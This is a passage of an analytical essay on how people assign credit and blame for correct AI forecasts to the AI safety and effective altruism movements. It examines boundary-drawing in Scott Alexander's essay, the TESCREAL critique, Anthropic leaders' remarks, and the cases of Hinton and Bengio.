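The panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. By Todd's figures, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Since the weighting made so little difference, the panel would have been too cautious with or without the extra effective altruists. The two kinds of expert may still differ in accuracy, because the panel's median could stay the same even if their forecasts differed.

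Murphy and colleagues also had to classify people who change jobs. When comparing groups, they count a computer scientist they found through academic papers who now works at an AI company as an industry expert. For weighting, they keep the person's original category, because it has to match the list of people they invited. Both choices are reasonable, and neither depends on whether the person's forecasts come true.

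In an earlier experiment, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and were still doing so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. The best-calibrated forecasts came from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and from Steinhardt himself. His success could count for either insiders or outsiders, because he works as a mainstream academic but also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and Christiano.

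Epoch AI has results for 421 forecasters whose views resemble those of many people in AI safety. For the end of 2025, their median forecast on FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it came to $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. This is a good record on benchmarks, but no mainstream group answered the same questions, so we can't tell from this whether people in AI safety forecast better than others. Most participants had also found the survey through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X.

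### Ranges, fractions and individuals

If nobody fixed the groups in advance, a writer can report results under several rules. Of the eight people who were right, between one and six were clearly insiders at the time, depending on the rule. That range is accurate but too wide to be much use by itself, and anyone can widen it by adding a rule that few people would defend. It helps to name a preferred rule, give its result, and state which conclusions hold under the others. In the invented example, safety stays ahead under the other rules, but the size of its lead changes.

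Fractional credit produces a single figure instead. If each borderline person in the invented example counts as half a safety person and half a mainstream one, safety has 10 successes among 50 people, or 20%, and the mainstream has 46 among 2,010, or 2.3%. The people have to be split along with their successes, because giving safety half of the 12 borderline successes without adding any people would raise its rate to 10 out of 40, or 25%.

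Each person could instead get a fraction of a point based on how many rules clearly count them as an insider. Judged by their status when they made their predictions, Christiano gets a full point, Legg a half, Sutton, Sutskever, Kaplan and McCandlish a quarter each, and Amodei and Hestness nothing. That credits AI safety with 2.5 of the eight successes, or 31%. With today's verdicts, the total is 4.75, or 59%. These numbers look more precise than they are, because the association rule, which lets in almost everyone, has as much weight as the work rule. They also don't show how much the rules disagree.

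The remaining option is to drop the groups and score individuals, so that labels can't affect the result. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* makes a similar point about lung cancer surgery. Surgeons who examine more lymph nodes find more hidden cancer and so reclassify patients into different stages, but this doesn't affect survival across all patients.

Dropping the groups doesn't remove every distortion. Overall survival had also risen in the 1985 study, and Feinstein and colleagues found that the later patients' survival was measured from a more favourable point in the illness. The choice of starting point can favour forecasters in the same way. Dating Amodei's views on scaling from an unpublished memo and the Baidu team's from a published paper makes him look earlier than he would if both dates came from publications.

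Scoring individuals also requires many forecasts from each person, preferably on the same questions, and the people in the five cases left only a few each. It leaves unanswered the original question of whether people who worried about AI made better predictions than those who didn't. But an individual record is more useful than a group label to someone who only wants to know whose forecasts to trust. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to identify the most accurate members of its expert panel and see what they believe about other topics.

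The 2022 tournament gives some reason to doubt that this will settle much about catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI, and found correlations close to zero. The questions also covered climate technology and weapons, so someone who was good at forecasting AI in particular might not have stood out.

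## Do claims of credit and blame move the boundary afterwards?

People who credit or blame AI safety usually decide who belongs to it after they know how things turned out. That doesn't make them wrong, since hardly anyone drew the boundary in advance, and a wide boundary can be as fair as a narrow one. The boundary has moved only if the same speaker or community uses a wider rule for successes than for failures, or counts people as insiders because they turned out to be right. Someone who credits the movement with everything it funded hasn't moved the boundary if they also count the disasters it funded.

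In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn described a similar habit among scientists, which he called boundary-work. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave popular lectures. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he stressed its usefulness, but when he compared it with engineering, he stressed that scientists seek knowledge for its own sake. Each description fits a good deal of science, and Tyndall may have believed both, so the pattern is visible only when the two are compared. Likewise, showing that someone has moved the boundary of AI safety requires at least two of their statements about who belongs to it.

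Gieryn thought people draw such boundaries to take over territory, shut out rivals, and protect their own group from blame. Claiming a famous paper for AI safety extends the field's territory, and calling a disgraced member an outsider protects the field from blame.

### Scott Alexander's list of achievements

Scott Alexander wrote *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) in the month that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism (EA), had collapsed a year earlier. Critics seemed to remember nothing about EA except these two events. Alexander answered with a list of accomplishments in global health, animal welfare and AI. He counted anything that EA had funded or done, and he admitted to "slightly conflating" effective altruism, rationalism and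 "AI doomerism".

His first AI entry is RLHF. He says in a footnote that at least two of the 2017 paper's six authors, including Christiano, identified as effective altruists. He doesn't name the other, but it is presumably not Amodei, because he says in another footnote that he can't tell whether Amodei is an effective altruist. He adds that the first people to give feedback were volunteers whom Christiano found among rationalists and effective altruists. According to the paper, contractors gave most of the feedback in the published experiments, so the volunteers may have helped with earlier trials.

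Alexander is stricter about claiming credit for chickens than for RLHF. The campaigns he looked at had moved about 800 million chickens out of cages, but he claims only 400 million because some of the organizations had no tie to effective altruism. He makes no such deduction for RLHF, where counting authors would have given the movement a third of the credit. He also claims RLAIF, a variant in which an AI system instead of a person compares the answers, because he recognizes at least eight of the paper's 51 authors, about a sixth, as effective altruists.

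Alexander's rule for assigning credit is generous, but he does not apply it to one of the two failures he names, which he describes as "Allying with a crypto billionaire who turned out to be a scammer". The billionaire, Bankman-Fried, had called himself an effective altruist for years, and the same self-description was enough to make Christiano's work an EA accomplishment. Alexander also names Bankman-Fried among the original investors when he explains why effective altruism can claim to have helped found Anthropic. He therefore treats Bankman-Fried as part of the movement when claiming credit for Anthropic, but as an ally when describing the fraud.

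This is the essay's clearest case of the boundary moving, though it may just be careless wording. Soon after, Alexander compares such scandals to an agent going rogue, treating Bankman-Fried as one of the movement's own. He also agrees that FTX was "genuinely bad".

He is more consistent about the other failure he lists, the firing of Altman. He lists the movement's seats on OpenAI's board as an accomplishment and the board's retreat as a mistake, so he counts the same people as insiders both times. He also says he doesn't know how to classify Adam D'Angelo, a board member who had never identified with effective altruism or the AI risk movement but had sided with the effective altruists. Counting D'Angelo as an insider because of that vote would have enlarged the group afterwards.

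When Pablo (2023) posted a link to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the most detailed criticism came from Eli Lifland, a forecaster. He doubted that all of the listed items were achievements, though he didn't dispute whose they were. He called the entries on RLHF and Anthropic controversial within AI safety, and was confused that the list included the OpenAI board, because Alexander later seemed to treat it as a negative.

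Lifland explained that the AI entries matter so much because the 200,000 lives Alexander credits to the movement are about 0.0025% of the world's population. Even ignoring future generations, an AI project that raised the risk of extinction by more than that would outweigh them. Another reader, Ben West, replied that Alexander was arguing from his critics' premises, which is fair when answering people who say a movement has done nothing. Lifland later added that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which answered part of Lifland's criticism.

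Alexander's rule is good enough to show that effective altruists have done things, but not that they were better than others at foreseeing what would work, because the movement gets credit under it for all of RLHF even though he could identify only some of the authors as members.

### People whom Matthews and Ngo remember

Matthews was trying to decide whom to trust, which does depend on who was right. He names three people he met at the 2015 conference: Askell, Shlegeris and Chris Olah, who was then at Google. He says that Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working on AI safety full-time, and that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. All three people he remembers became prominent in AI, and an attendee who had confidently backed the wrong approach would have been much easier to forget. People can therefore be counted as insiders because they turned out right, even if nobody acts in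 bad faith. A list of everyone at the conference, with what each of them expected, would correct for this.

Matthews also widens the group during his essay. He says he now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI more than a decade ago. As evidence he cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who made very accurate forecasts for 2025, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was still at school in 2015. In 2024 Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the real figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. Trusting younger people who share the older group's outlook is reasonable, but then their failures have to count as well. Matthews does report that Cotra and Wildeford expected AI companies to earn much less than the companies did. He doesn't mention anyone from the same circle whose forecasts went badly, such as the OpenAI safety team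 that worried GPT-3 might reach the level of AGI.

Ngo was more systematic, sorting people in AI safety into waves by when they arrived. He named eleven "founders" who established the field's early institutions and ideas before about 2015: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Legg, Alexander, Karnofsky, Anders, Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Wei Dai and Robin Hanson. He put Christiano and Olah in a second wave of people who joined or supported the founders, and himself in a third. He warned that he was relying on fuzzy intuitions, gossip and other unreliable sources.

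Hanson is a surprising choice if Ngo's list of founders was meant to flatter the group. He spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's view that AI could improve very suddenly, and in 2012 he made a poor forecast, extrapolating from experts' estimates of past progress to conclude that human-level AI might take centuries. Including Legg does help the group, because he was building AI for a living and gives the founders one of their few dated successes on scaling. But he is the only one of the eight people with correct early predictions in the tally who is on the list, so Ngo doesn't seem to have chosen its members for their success on scaling.

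But he uses it to support the broader opinion that the people who were there from the beginning are still the best thinkers in the field. He judges this partly by how insightful he finds his conversations with them. If those conversations also influenced whom he remembered as a founder, the argument is circular. He could avoid this by using a list made in 2010.

Ngo drew up his list in reply to a reader who raised a different problem. The reader knew of about a dozen people from one college who had gone into AI safety full-time, far more than from other colleges at the same university. That suggests that the idea spread among them through friendship. If so, counting them as a dozen people who each foresaw the importance of AI would count one person's judgment a dozen times.

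In "Insiders and Outsiders" (1972), the sociologist Robert Merton discussed the claim that only members of a group can understand it, and the opposite claim that only outsiders, who have no loyalty to it, can see it clearly. He objected to both because nobody belongs to just one group. Legg, for example, was a student of machine intelligence, a reader of futurists, a company founder and a man who feared superintelligence. Anyone who credits his forecast to AI safety has to argue that his fear helped him see what was coming, but he seems to have got his dates from hardware trends.

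### Blame and the TESCREAL bundle

Critics of the movement draw a much wider boundary. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans, and Extropians and Cosmists want the results to spread through space. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence fairly soon. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In a public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they needed the acronym because people like Bostrom had ties to nearly all seven movements, and listing them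 each time became unmanageable.

In a 2024 paper they used the term to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they traced the goal back through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics, drawing on the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though not everyone who works on it subscribes to them. Torres's reference entry, *TESCREAL*, names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in the race.

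Much of the case rests on money. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which retells the paper for a general audience, lists Musk, Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as early backers of DeepMind. Thiel had also given more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies. Some people in AI safety say much the same about their own movement, often with regret. They point out that Thiel met DeepMind's founders through an event Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Altman has called Yudkowsky critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

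This rule is close to Alexander's. He also counts funding and claims Anthropic for effective altruism. He and the critics agree that Anthropic counts as an insider, but they disagree about whether founding it was good.

If critics applied the rule to successes too, they would have to give the movement more credit than most of them would want to. If a company belongs to the movement because of its founders and funders, so do the 2017 paper on human preferences, the 2020 scaling laws, and DeepMind's 2022 correction of them. Of the main technical papers on scaling, only Baidu's would count as mainstream. The bundle also includes Ray Kurzweil, whose estimates of computing power Legg used, so the movement would get credit for forecasting that cheaper hardware would lead to general AI.

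Gebru and Torres can reply that they are making a claim about motives, not keeping a tally. Someone can argue that an ideology led to a company without deciding whether each employee is an adherent. Their rule for membership passes the test, because they don't narrow it for the movement's successes. Gebru even supports part of the case for credit, recalling that the people worrying about superintelligence a decade earlier were fringe and that many in the field laughed at them.

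The retellings are less careful. Globaia lists Open Philanthropy as giving $5.16 million to xAI, Musk's AI company. According to the note below, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. By that standard, a movement is responsible for any company advised by someone it has funded. Globaia's timeline also mentions Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI under the company's founding in 2015, though the grant came in 2017. A reader who trusts the timeline will think that effective altruists helped start OpenAI.

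Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes the most useful objection to the grouping itself. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan grants that they share assumptions, such as that AI will shape the whole future, just as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. Pointing out those assumptions is helpful to a newcomer. But Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting them all, when it's not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

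Torres distinguishes "doomers" from accelerationists, but treats them as two schools within one movement that differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That difference is central to the question of who foresaw what, because a group that contains both Yudkowsky and Andreessen has predicted both catastrophe and abundance, and can claim success either way. Andreessen has at least described himself as a member, though perhaps not seriously. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while.

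Torres also belonged to the longtermist movement for years before turning against it. In their conversation, Gebru treats this as a reason Torres knows the literature so well. Torres claims both an insider's knowledge and an outsider's independence, a combination Merton would have recognized. A count of insiders based on people's positions today would exclude those who have left, such as Torres, along with anything they got right or wrong as members.

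### Blame from inside the movement

The effective altruist henryaj, who had joined the movement by about 2013, offers a more direct comparison because he uses the same boundary to credit the movement with being right and to blame it for harm. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, he accepts Matthews's view that the movement saw AI coming, but argues that this made things worse. He says that Christiano and Amodei, "both early EAs", co-invented RLHF, and that "a small cadre of EAs" worked out scaling laws early. RLHF and scaling laws both turned out to be essential for building what the movement feared. He admits that all of it might have happened anyway.

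His boundary doesn't move, but it is too wide for scaling, since only one of the 2020 paper's ten authors had a clear record in AI safety at the time. Henryaj has better evidence about what happened next, quoting the journalist Karen Hao's account of Amodei pressing OpenAI to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one language model when many colleagues doubted it would work. If that is accurate, Amodei deserves much of the credit or blame for the size of GPT-3, whatever label he had.

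Alexander doesn't list scaling, although he could have claimed it under his own rule. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund OpenAI, so he could have added the scaling laws and GPT-3 to RLHF. Perhaps he left them out because many people in AI safety regret them, which would mean he applied a narrower rule to things the movement wishes it hadn't done. It could equally be an oversight in a list he calls "very incomplete".

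The same people can thus be in or out depending on whether someone is listing successes or failures:

| Person | In a list of successes | In an account of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | A prominent figure whom the movement persuaded (Alexander) | A member of the bundle under several of its labels (Jaiswal) |
| Dario Amodei | Impossible to tell whether he is an effective altruist (Alexander) | An early effective altruist (henryaj) |
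| Sam Bankman-Fried | An investor who helps make Anthropic an EA accomplishment (Alexander) | An ally who turned out to be a scammer (Alexander) |

Only the last row shows one speaker using two rules. The others show different people disagreeing, as one would expect from a large movement and its critics. It would be unfair to combine an enthusiast's claims with a pessimist's regrets and accuse the community of inconsistency.

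### Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism

Some people move themselves relative to the boundary. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell, by then responsible for the character of Anthropic's models, said in the same article that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

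Many effective altruists found this hard to believe. Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main institutions. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic's technical staff that January. Her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a tenth of their income, and Askell was the 67th. Dario had also shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano. One of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some readers on the movement's forum found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were both excited about effective altruism, though others thought it unfair to quote it.

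Amodei said more in a later interview, where she compared herself and her brother to people who partly agree with a political ideology but have no political affiliation. This fits the record better, because the Amodeis seem never to have called themselves members in public. Admiring a movement's ideas, taking its donors' money and marrying one of its leaders make someone an insider by association, even if they don't describe themselves as one.

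The effective altruist label helped with hiring and funding before FTX collapsed in November 2022, but afterwards it invited questions about fraud, which gave an obvious incentive to keep a distance. A more respectable reason is that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists, as an employee who identifies as one pointed out on the forum. The employee thought the quotes in Wired were misleading on their own, and described Anthropic as far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much less close than an actual EA organisation.

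Dario Amodei's remarks don't meet the test for a moved boundary, although they look like protective boundary-work. Anthropic's leaders haven't claimed effective altruism's successes while disowning its failures. When Amodei takes credit for scaling, he shares it with a small group of colleagues at OpenAI, not with effective altruism. None of Anthropic's leaders has given up the AI safety label either, so a tally for AI safety stays the same while one for effective altruism changes.

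Outsiders have taken little notice of the distinction. Orlowski (2026) begins *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* with a newspaper profile of Askell, and treats Anthropic's document on how its models should behave as an expression of the effective altruist agenda.

### Researchers who had known all along

By Branwen's account, mainstream researchers have also revised their story of what they expected. He recalls that when GPT-3 came out on 28 May 2020, the usual reaction was to call it a disappointing paper and a colossal waste of computation. Half a year later it had won a best paper award, and researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". By 2022, he writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, people dismissed the same result as boringly obvious because a bigger model would of course do better.

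If he is right, this fails the test more plainly than anything in Alexander's essay, because it recasts scepticism as foresight after the event and leaves no record of who had been sceptical. But Branwen names none of these researchers, and he was on the other side of the argument. Some of them may also have been telling the truth. The Baidu team wrote in 2017 that people already widely believed larger models with more data would be more accurate. A researcher could have shared that belief without expecting a large model to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and could later have mistaken the first belief for the second.

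Psychologists know this mistake well. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, though they had nothing to gain from this. Not every surprise has led to such claims. Branwen wrote in 2022 that he hadn't seen anyone even try to explain afterwards why people should have expected diffusion models, the method that took over image generation after 2020, to succeed.

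Christiano's and Amodei's memories of how few people agreed with them deserve the same caution, because a claim to have been nearly alone makes the success look larger.

### Hinton and Bengio

The case of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio is the best test of the reference date. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and all three had believed in neural networks when few others did. In 2003 Bengio and his colleagues published one of the first neural networks that learned to predict the next word of a text, which is the task developers now train language models on. Hinton supervised Sutskever and Krizhevsky when they built their image recognition network in 2012.

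In 2023, two of the three became leading voices on AI risk. Hinton, who left Google that year, had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio cut his estimate from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years. In May both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio has since led an international report on AI safety and founded a non-profit to design safer systems. LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated.

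Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had similar records on deep learning until 2022. Classifying people by their status today credits AI safety with everything Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's three most honoured pioneers, got right over 30 years, and leaves LeCun in mainstream machine learning. Classifying them by their status in 2012 puts all three in the mainstream.

Hinton is a slightly harder case because he had voiced pessimism before 2023. Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the New Yorker in 2015 that Hinton had told Bostrom he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Hinton also said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Under a loose belief rule, he might have been an insider eight years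 before he resigned. But he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and it is hard to see how that belief could have guided his research in the decades before.

Adding Bengio is also awkward because he spent part of the 2010s arguing that more data and larger networks would not be enough for deep learning to reason as people do, and that it needed new ideas. Counting him as an insider would bring in that scepticism about scaling along with his work that led to today's language models. Counting Hinton would bring in his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten, though hospitals still employ many radiologists.

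Alexander says that effective altruists built up the field until Hinton, Bengio, Altman and others endorsed it. This treats them as converts, though he could have claimed some of them as members. His description is fair, and it also helps the case for AI safety. When a pioneer of deep learning who owed the movement nothing comes to share its fears, his agreement is some independent evidence that the fears are reasonable. If he had been a member all along, his agreement would be no more surprising than Yudkowsky's. A speaker who cites Hinton as an outsider who agrees, then credits the movement with his discoveries, has moved the boundary.

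### Telling honest changes from self-serving ones

All of this has innocent explanations. People change their minds, as Hinton says he did when he saw what the new models could do. A field that grows from a few dozen people to thousands will recruit some with distinguished pasts. Labels also change meaning, so someone who gave to global health charities in 2010 may not recognize what people meant by effective altruism in 2025.

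Dated statements are the best evidence for telling these cases apart from redrawing the boundary afterwards. If a researcher claims to have expected GPT-3, an email or a talk from before May 2020 would support the claim, and a colleague's notes might. If Anthropic's leaders had said in 2019, when the label did no harm to their reputation, that they shared the movement's ideas but weren't members, their later remarks would look like a settled view. If they first denied membership only after FTX collapsed, the denial would look more like an attempt to protect their reputation.

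An honest account of a convert's record includes failed predictions, such as Hinton's about radiologists and Sutskever's about robots. A speaker who mentions only new members' successes, or credits the group with work they did before joining, is redrawing the boundary rather than describing the group's growth. What people gave up or risked by joining is also informative, though less so. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak about risk, but he was 75 and had been thinking of retiring, whereas a young academic who took up AI safety in 2012 risked a career.

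For speakers like Alexander, a researcher could test the rule by describing each success and failure only by its ties to the movement, such as the share of authors or executives who identified with it and how much of the money came from its donors. Raters who didn't know which event they were judging would then decide whether it belonged to effective altruism. RLHF would appear as a project with two known effective altruists among six authors, at two companies, one of which had a grant from the movement's largest funder. FTX would appear as a company whose founder was an effective altruist and gave large sums to the movement's causes. Raters who accepted RLHF and rejected FTX would need a reason unrelated to how either turned out.
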